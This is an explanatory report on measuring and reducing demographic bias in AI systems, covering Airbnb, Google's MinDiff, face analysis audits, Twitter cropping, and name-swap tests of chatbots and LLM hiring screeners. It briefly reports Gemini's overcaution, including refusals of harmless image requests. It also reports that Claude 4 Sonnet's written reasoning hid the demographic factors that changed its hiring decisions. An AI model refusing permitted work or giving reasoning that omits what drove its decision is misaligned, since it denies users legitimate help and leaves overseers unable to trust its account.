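A host who rejects a guest because of race acts on the race they perceive, which may differ from the one the guest would report. Airbnb therefore measures perceived race with Project Lighthouse, a tool it launched in the United States in 2020. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman et al., 2022) describes how it works. Airbnb groups guests with similar records of acceptances and rejections, so that no record identifies one person. It encrypts their first names and profile photos so that only an outside partner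 can read them. The partner labels each guest's perceived race, and Airbnb then changes some of the labels so that a group of matching records can't reveal a guest's label with certainty. In simulations, this anonymisation raised the smallest change Airbnb could detect by up to 20%, which larger samples can offset. Airbnb's *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) describes tests of whether the data remain good enough to use.

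Airbnb reports a "booking success rate", the share of attempted reservations that go through. The 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with the 2023 figures. The last row of the table is calculated from the update's figures.

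| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Black guests' failure rate relative to white guests' | 1.46 times | 1.37 times |

The gap in percentage points nearly halved, but the ratio of Black guests' failure rate to white guests' fell much less. White guests' failure rate dropped by 36%, and if Black guests' rate had dropped by the same proportion, the gap would have been about 1.7 points. Roughly three-quarters of the narrowing therefore came from bookings failing less often for everyone.

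Airbnb credits several product changes. It made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which lets them reserve without a host's approval. Some hosts had limited Instant Book to guests recommended by every past host, and Airbnb adopted a broader definition of a good record. It also made pending requests more prominent, so that fewer went unanswered. Lighthouse had shown that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, so Airbnb made it easier for people travelling on someone else's booking to receive one. The update has no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

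The success rate is also a poor measure of hosts' prejudice. The Spokesman-Review reported that most reservations in the first analysis were instant bookings, and that guests perceived as Black or Latino used that option less, largely because many had no reviews. So part of the gap could arise without any host rejecting a guest because of race. The race labels also don't quite match what hosts see. The partner judges race from a guest's photo and name together, but Airbnb now shows hosts the photo only after the booking is confirmed.

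### Skin tone in images

Teams whose software analyses or produces pictures can label skin tone instead of race. Google released the Monk Skin Tone Scale, developed with the sociologist Ellis Monk, for this purpose in 2022. It has ten shades, compared with six on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to classify how skin reacts to sun. A team can use the Monk scale to check whether a camera feature fails more often on darker skin, or whether an image search returns mostly light-skinned people.

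Lighting and camera settings change how skin looks, and two annotators may choose different shades for the same photo. These errors mix up photos of neighbouring shades, which tends to hide differences between those shades. The skin-tone scale can't replace data on race, since people of one race vary widely in skin tone, and it can't help with a system that handles only text.

### Privacy and liability

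Records of people's race can leak, and companies can misuse them. If a company infers race instead, people may not know that it is guessing, let alone have agreed to it. One of Andrus and colleagues' interviewees, who worked in hiring, was "deeply opposed" to such guessing. Another interviewee's social media company asked users whether they would share more about themselves. The users refused because they suspected the company would use their answers to decide what not to show them.

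Encryption and outside partners reduce the risk of leaks, and an opt-out gives people some control. Someone still has to decide which groups to count and what to do about a gap between them, and Andrus and colleagues worry that handing the data to a third party makes it more likely that nobody will.

Companies also fear that measuring bias will create evidence against them. One product manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the chance that the results would leak or come up in a lawsuit. Andrus and colleagues conclude that where the law is unclear, doing nothing is often safest for a company. Doing nothing protects a company less once outsiders start measuring bias themselves, and interviewees said that companies began limited data collection after public criticism. Andrus and colleagues want clearer law on both privacy and discrimination, but they don't think companies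 should simply collect more data. They recommend that a company first decide what its fairness work is for and give the relevant teams the power to act.

One healthcare team's model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language, and the team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language materials about the infection. The team would have missed this if it had deleted the language field to avoid discrimination.

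## Methods for reducing bias and how they fare in offline tests

A team that has measured a gap between groups can change the data (pre-processing), the way the model trains (in-processing), or the model's output (post-processing). Engineers usually try these methods first in offline tests, where they run the model on stored examples with known correct answers and don't show users the results.

### Changing the data

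Collecting more data helps when a group has too few examples, and it can make the model more accurate overall, but it doesn't correct labels that reflect prejudice. The invented hiring data from earlier had such labels. In that data, 400 of 1,000 men got interviews, compared with 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women.

Reweighting keeps those records but changes how much each one counts in training. A common formula gives an example from group a with label y the weight

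w(a, y) = P(A=a) × P(Y=y) / P(A=a, Y=y)

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Overall, 30% of applicants got an interview, so 300 women would have got one if sex had made no difference. Only 200 did, so each of them gets a weight of 300/200, or 1.5. Each interviewed man gets 0.75, each rejected woman 0.875 and each rejected man about 1.17. The training program then multiplies the model's error on each example by that example's weight. In the weighted data, the interview rate is 30% for men, women and applicants from the women's college that had worked as a proxy for sex, so marking the college down no longer reduces the model's training error.

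Engineers need to know the sex of the people in the training data, but not of future applicants. The formula assumes that both groups should have the same base rate. If the true base rates differ, the model learns false ones and its accuracy falls. The weights also correct only each group's average, so if recruiters had been harsher on the college's graduates than on other women, part of the penalty would remain. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) searches for good weights instead of calculating them from a formula, and finds that the benefit depends on which fairness objective the search optimizes.

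A team can also add records. Adding 333 interviewed women to the hiring data would raise the women's rate to 40%, while adding 1,000 rejected men instead would lower the men's to 20%. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes a framework that maps combinations of such changes for a bank's loan data, so the bank can find one that removes the gap within its practical limits. It also warns that most learning methods depend on representative data. Adding 1,000 rejected men would make the hiring data fairer by this measure but less representative of the people who apply. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that data methods work with almost any model but often give no strong guarantee about how much accuracy the model will lose.

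### Adding a penalty during training

Google's MinDiff adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, which engineers call the loss. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, define it as

Loss(X, Y) = L_primary(f(X), Y) + λ × MMD(f(X₀), f(X₁) | Y=0)

In a moderation classifier, f(X) is the model's estimated probability that a post breaks the rules, Y is the post's true label, and L_primary is the ordinary prediction error. The second term compares the scores of harmless posts (Y=0) from two groups, 0 and 1. Engineers choose the term's weight, λ. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, and larger values put more weight on reducing the gap between the groups' scores.

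MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It uses a kernel, k, which measures how similar two scores s and t are. One version in the paper is k(s, t) = exp(−(s−t)²/0.1²), which is 1 for identical scores, 0.37 for scores 0.1 apart and almost 0 for scores 0.3 apart. Then

MMD = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

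Suppose two harmless posts from one group score 0.1 and 0.2, and two from the other score 0.3 and 0.4. The average similarity between scores is 0.684 within each group, counting each score's similarity to itself, and 0.101 between the groups. The penalty is therefore about 1.17 (0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101). If both groups' posts scored 0.1 and 0.2, all three averages would be 0.684 and the penalty would be zero. Training therefore pulls the two sets of scores together, unless keeping them apart reduces the ordinary error by more than the penalty adds.

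An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between score and group. Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, explain that this essentially equalised the average and variance of the scores, but the distributions could still differ. Suppose a fifth of group A's harmless posts score 0.7 and the rest 0.2, while half of group B's score 0.1 and half 0.5. The averages (0.3) and variances match, but a cut-off of 0.6 removes 20% of group A's harmless posts and none of group B's.

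Prost and colleagues compared the two penalties on Adult, a public dataset of census records for over 40,000 people. The model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the fairness measure was the gap in false positive rates between men and women. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and the gap was 12 points. The correlation penalty could narrow the gap to 2 points, but accuracy then fell to about 65%, lower than the roughly 75% accuracy of guessing that everyone earned less than $50,000. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 1 point with accuracy still above 83%.

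The same paper reports results from two unnamed production systems at Google. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, and performance on the main task did not drop. A nearly threefold difference is still large, and the paper gives no ratio for the classifier without a penalty, so MinDiff's total effect is unclear. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty cut the gap in pairwise accuracy by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, leaving about 14% of the original.

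MinDiff needs group labels for only a sample of the training data, and none when the model is in use. This mattered to Google because many users never state their demographics or later delete them. Google had also tried adversarial training, in which a second model predicts people's group from the classifier's output and the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. Prost and Beutel write that adversarial training too often made models break down during training, which discouraged product teams from using it. By 2020 Google had launched improvements from the MinDiff work in several classifiers that moderate content. TensorFlow's guide for engineers, *MinDiff overview*, leaves the balance between fairness and performance to the product owner.

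*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends the penalty to more than two groups by comparing each group's scores with the overall distribution. For equalized odds, it also compares scores among the rule-breaking posts. Neither version can correct bad labels. For example, a penalty calculated on harmless posts leaves out any that reviewers wrongly labelled as rule-breaking.

### Adjusting the output

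Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper on equal opportunity proposed keeping the trained model unchanged and giving each group its own cut-off. In the earlier moderation example, the classifier wrongly removed 20% of group A's harmless posts and 5% of group B's. Suppose its cut-off was 0.5, and the team raises it to 0.7 for group A only. If 75 of the 100 wrongly removed posts scored between 0.5 and 0.7, they now stay up, and group A's false positive rate drops to 5%. But if 100 rule-breaking posts scored in the same range, they stay up too, so recall in group A falls from 80% to 60%, and accuracy from 80% to 77.5%.

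Recalibration changes the scores instead. The team takes a labelled sample from each group and checks what share of the posts with a given score broke the rules. If half of group A's posts that scored 0.7 broke the rules, the system converts 0.7 to 0.5 for that group. This can improve accuracy by correcting wrong scores, but it doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates across groups.

Both methods avoid retraining, as does re-ranking, which changes the order of results after the model has scored them. But group cut-offs and group recalibration require the system to know each user's group when it makes a decision. Prost and Beutel say this is often impossible in practice, partly for privacy reasons. These methods also openly treat people differently because of their group, which discrimination law may forbid.

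### How the methods compare

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* expects training methods to give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy because they optimise both at once. That is reasonable, but a small loss of overall accuracy doesn't show which groups bear it. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites an evaluation of mitigation methods on computer-vision tasks, which found that they improved fairness by making performance worse for every group. A team that tracks only the gap between groups would count this "levelling down" as a success. *Software Fairness Dilemma* found no comparable earlier work on tabular data (data in rows and columns), which most fairness research uses.

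Toolkits make it easier to try several methods on the same data. AIF360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, are free and include fairness metrics and methods of all three kinds. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) adds FairPrep, a test bench built on AIF360, to address what it describes as a lack of standard tests for data methods. FairPrep runs these methods on several datasets and models and reports fairness alongside accuracy. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% used data methods and 44.8% used training methods, and some combined several kinds.

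A gain on one dataset may also disappear when the data change. The cut-off of 0.7 gives group A a false positive rate of 5% only as long as 5% of its harmless posts score above 0.7. A new slang term could double that share without any change to the model. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) distinguishes fairness on data like the training data from fairness that survives such a change, and proposes an additional penalty to improve the latter. The penalty matches the two groups on curvature (roughly, how sharply the model's error changes around each example), so that a change in the data is less likely to hurt one group much more than the other. Even with this penalty, a team needs to measure the gap again as its data change.

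### Face analysis since Gender Shades

Outsiders have rarely been able to measure the same commercial products before and after a repair. Face analysis software, which guesses traits such as sex or age from a photo, is an exception. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned people, so the researchers built a more balanced one from photos of parliamentarians and compared error rates by combination of skin type and sex. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

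In December 2017, the researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, and they named the companies publicly two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest subgroup error rates.

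| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall, so narrowing the gap made these products more accurate. The companies' statements suggest that they relied mainly on more diverse training data, though they published few details. Public naming probably helped, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell from the comparison whether they improved less than the named companies.

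Results can also depend heavily on the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97% in their re-audit. Collecting more data also raised a consent problem, because IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to be included.

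These figures are now out of date, and improvement at guessing sex doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for face recognition, which matches photos of the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in controlled settings such as passport checks at about one in 1,000, but finds that gaps between groups remain. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, explains that false match rates can differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, for example because the training data included too few faces from one group. For face analysis, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update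 show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups were falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results.

### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter largely stopped using its photo-cropping model in response to bias. In 2018 the company had begun cropping photo previews with software trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look. The software scored points across a picture and centred the crop on the highest-scoring one. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the crops seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes two such pictures, one of a Zoom call whose preview showed a white user instead of his Black colleague, and another of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell whose preview showed McConnell.

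Twitter had tested its image-cropping software before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) says that testers joined faces from two demographic groups into one image, recorded which face got the top score, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, chance can move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

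Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger version at the company, with photos of celebrities and 10,000 pairs for each comparison. This reduced the margin of error to 1 point. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from an even split, which correspond to these shares:

| Comparison | Where the top score fell |
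|---|---|
| Women and men | On women 58% of the time |
| White and Black people | On white people 54% |
| White and Black women | On white women 57% |
| White and Black men | On white men 52% |

The preferences came partly from the pictures as a whole. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately before comparing them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women shrank. The researchers speculate that lighter skin stood out more because most of the photos had dark backgrounds. They are more confident about the effect of always using the highest score, which gives one face the whole preview every time anyone posts the picture, even if another face scores almost the same.

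Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each sex and found that at most three crops per hundred missed the head, usually because the software had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, found that Twitter's crop focused on the body in 138 (41%) of 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events. These outside researchers had deliberately chosen photos with logos in the background, and the software often focused on those logos. The two results are compatible because a fault that is rare in general can be common in one kind of picture, and people post that kind often enough to notice the fault.

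Yee and colleagues considered several ways to fix Twitter's automatic cropping. Choosing the centre of the crop at random, in proportion to the model's scores, would give similar pictures unpredictably different crops. Averaging the high-scoring points could centre the crop on the empty space between two people. Letting users choose the centre would give them control but also more work. The researchers recommended replacing the automatic crop, because even a model with perfect demographic parity would still determine how people appeared. After a trial in March 2021, Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions in full to all its mobile users that May. The full photos took up more of the space that cropping had been introduced to save. This solution isn't always available, since a job site, for example, has to list some candidates above others.

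Twitter then invited outsiders to look for more faults. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that the competition opened on 30 July 2021 and awarded $7,000 in prizes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says the winning entry showed that the software preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely chose people with white hair and preferred English to Arabic script in memes. Yee and colleagues' tests had not covered age, weight or language. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the cropping software relatively unimportant. Outsiders could already test it by posting pictures, but Twitter did not open the algorithms behind its timeline or ads.

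### What offline tests miss

An offline test holds people's behaviour fixed, so it misses how they share or act on a system's results. Yee and colleagues expected resharing to amplify the cropping bias, because a few pictures reach a huge audience and everyone sees the same crop, but did not measure this. The Federation of American Scientists describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin after face recognition software matched him to a grainy image of a partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he had not committed. A test on clear portraits would not have revealed that risk.

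Users also react to changes meant to reduce bias. If a moderation team stops wrongly removing a group's posts, members of that group may post more, and people who want to abuse them may learn what the team now allows. A fairer recommender system shows people items that the old one rarely showed, so engineers can't tell from stored clicks whether users will like them.

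## Tests of bias in chatbots and image generators

A chatbot's answers are open-ended, so there is often no correct answer to check them against, whereas someone can check whether a moderation classifier was right to remove a post or leave it up. Suppose two users with the same work history ask for a cover letter, and one letter calls its writer "supportive" while the other says "ambitious". Both letters are competent, and any bias is in the tone. Other answers may contain a stereotype or leave out advice that a different user would have received.

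Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in huge collections of human text and pick up stereotypes from that text. Companies then adjust the models in a second stage, called post-training, by rewarding the kinds of answers they want.

### How a name-swap test works

Economists have long tested employers by sending them identical job applications under different names. The chatbot version goes like this:

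1. Choose a request, such as "Suggest five careers for me".
2. Add a name that people associate with one group, such as Ashley, or state the user's identity outright.
3. Send the same request again with a name from another group, such as Brian, and change nothing else.
4. Compare the answers. If the answer is a number, subtract one from the other. If it is text, a person or another language model judges whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
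5. Repeat this with many requests and many names, so that the associations of one name don't decide the result.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In their hiring study, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated some identical requests to see how much the answers varied by chance. They also note that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a difference in results between two names isn't necessarily due to race.

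Graders can report stereotypes that aren't there. One way to check for this is to swap the labels showing who received each answer. If a grader finds a harmful stereotype in 3% of pairs when the answers given to Ashley and Brian are labeled correctly, and in 2% of the same pairs when the labels are swapped, only the 1-percentage-point difference is evidence that the chatbot follows the stereotype.

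A name-swap test also misses any bias that appears regardless of the user's name. If a chatbot makes the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man in everyone's stories, the test will find no difference between Ashley's stories and Brian's.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness study

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested six of OpenAI's models with name swaps. "First-person fairness" means fairness to the person using the chatbot, such as a user who wants help writing a résumé, rather than to someone the system is judging, such as a stranger whose résumé it screens. The study used 1.1 million prompts covering 66 tasks, with names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups.

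GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers, partly so that employees wouldn't have to read users' conversations. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The study's findings on gender are therefore much more trustworthy than its findings on ethnicity.

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, puts the rate of harmful stereotypes at around 0.1% overall, and at up to about 1% in some areas for older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate of any model. Open-ended tasks with long answers, especially writing a story, had the highest rates among tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training significantly reduced the stereotypes. A rate of 0.1% is close to negligible for any one user, but a service that answered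 100 million requests a day from users whose names it knew would still produce about 100,000 answers with harmful stereotypes.

OpenAI now repeats the test for new models and describes it in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with a release, including the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. In the card for GPT-5.6, also from 2026, OpenAI describes a set of over 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. The company considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it publishes the measured gap divided by 10. A model with a gap of 5% on the hard prompts would get a score of 0.5%. OpenAI charts the models' scores in the card but does not discuss them.

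This version is useful for comparing one OpenAI model with the next, but its score may not match the rate in everyday use.

Dividing by 10 assumes the prompts are as unusually hard for every new model as they were for the older one. A newer model may also have stopped producing the old stereotypes and started producing others that these prompts don't reveal. The test compares only male and female names, so it doesn't measure racial bias.

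### Language models that screen job applicants

Hiring tests are easier to score, because the model can answer yes or no. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White or male candidates.

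| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023, and the only one that favoured White or male candidates. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Every later model either favoured Black candidates or showed no clear racial gap, and in the gender test they all either favoured women or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first overcorrected the bias and has since brought some models back towards neutral, but they didn't test this explanation.

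Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black candidates by 3 points overall, but it gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Most of those differences cancelled out in the overall figure. Some would probably also occur between two names of the same race, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of their name.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show that the results of hiring tests depend heavily on the set-up. When they added instructions against bias to simple tests from earlier research, the gaps between demographic groups almost vanished, whether the instructions were a short legal reminder or a detailed statement of fairness principles. Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and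 a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's description of its culture praises diversity, but the gap remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases. The prompt still included instructions against bias, which may have contributed. But they can't fully explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues' prompt had no such instruction and most of the newer models still favoured the same groups, though less strongly.

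Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter would not have detected the bias by reading it.

Keita and colleagues measured salary estimates instead and found a bias in the opposite direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, both in the role of an ordinary recruiter and in that of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1% to 2.8%. In the recruiter role, GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was $899 higher for men.

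Besides the different names, the men's résumés used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The wording raised the men's estimates in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Deleting names would therefore leave much of the gap in place.

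A model can invite women to interviews slightly more often and still suggest paying them less, so an employer has to test the specific decision it wants to automate. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines another output, the résumé summaries that models write for someone else to read. The order of the candidates can also affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a hiring audit in India, cites a study in which a model's preference for one position in a comparison was about as large as the demographic effects being tested. It also cites evidence that models shortlist dominant-caste names more often, which a test designed around American racial groups would miss.

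### Editing a model's internal activations

Because instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They ran the model on examples that signalled different races, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages as a "race direction". They found a gender direction the same way. For each direction, the edit is

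v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the average position along u is 2 for Black candidates and 6 for White candidates, so the midpoint is 4. Activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. The rest of the activation stays the same, but the model can no longer use the position along u to tell the candidates apart.

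This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé signalled race through a college rather than a name, for example by listing an alumni group at Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

That is a much better result than prompting achieved, but the method needs access to the model's internals. An employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it, and Karvonen and Marks could use it only on four open models. They also tested only two races and two genders, without detailed job descriptions.

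### Political even-handedness

Engineers can swap political positions much as they swap names. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay arguing for the Democratic approach to healthcare and one arguing for the Republican approach. A grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported, a quality Anthropic calls even-handedness. The grader separately records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses the request.

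| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing views from 28% to 35%.

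The comparison isn't quite like for like because Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt included recently added instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests the company's models on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among older models, o3 scored as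 high as 0.138 and GPT-4o as high as 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

OpenAI's neutral questions produced little bias, while its charged questions produced more, with liberal ones having a stronger effect than conservative ones. The models may lean left and go along more readily with liberal users, or OpenAI's liberal questions may have been more provocative.

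OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share among political answers could be much higher. If 1 answer in 1,000 were political, for example, 0.01% of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Both tests are open to criticism because each company chose the definition of bias, wrote the questions and used its own model as the grader. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) complains that OpenAI never really defines bias. Anthropic did more to check its grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't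 prove that they are right.

Outside raters have judged chatbots less favorably. Harrison (2025) reports on research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting could make many models more neutral, and more users trusted the resulting answers. Perceptions are also an imperfect measure, since an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it. Measuring even-handedness has a related weakness, because two essays with equally strong evidence would be balanced but misleading if most of the research on a topic points one way. Companies will have to keep choosing between such measures, partly because US federal rules now address ideological neutrality in AI.

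### Gemini's images and the argument over correction

To test an image generator, engineers can request "a doctor" 100 times and count who appears. They then have to decide what the count should be, as Google did with its search results for "CEO". In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot showed a range of people even in pictures that should have shown only a particular group.

Users posted Gemini images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) also reports that Gemini apparently refused to generate images of white people. Google paused the image feature on 22 February, about three weeks after launching it. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, admitted in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected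 for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a wide range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith attempt that went wrong.

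People who want stronger correction can point out that an uncorrected generator isn't neutral, because its pictures depend on which photos people happened to take, upload and label. If almost every doctor it draws is a white man, it repeats a stereotype to its users. On this view, Google's aim was right but its correction was too crude. A better system would vary the people it draws unless the user had specified them.

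Apart from the historical mistakes, critics of correction object that a company that adds diversity to a picture changes what the user asked for, usually without telling them, to fit its own idea of how society should look. They argue that skewed data at least isn't a deliberate choice to treat groups differently. Users can also ask for variety if they want it, but they can't easily turn off an adjustment they don't know about.

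The hiring results raise the same disagreement, with more at stake. Gao and colleagues consider a systematic preference unfair in either direction. Someone might defend a model's small preference for Black candidates because human recruiters have tended to favour White ones, but the candidates who benefit aren't necessarily those whom recruiters turned away, and the White candidate who loses an interview has the same résumé as the Black candidate who gets it.

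Better testing of image generators could settle part of the dispute. A team could use one set of prompts that leave open who should appear, such as "a doctor", and another that determines who should appear, such as "a Viking warrior in the year 900". Gemini's tuning would have done well on the first set and badly on the second. Few people defend errors on the second set, so the remaining disagreement would be about the first.

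## What platforms report from live experiments

In an A/B test, a company gives a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and leaves the rest with the old one. Because the assignment is random, any difference in behaviour between the groups beyond random variation comes from the change. Unlike an offline test, an A/B test measures how people respond to the change.

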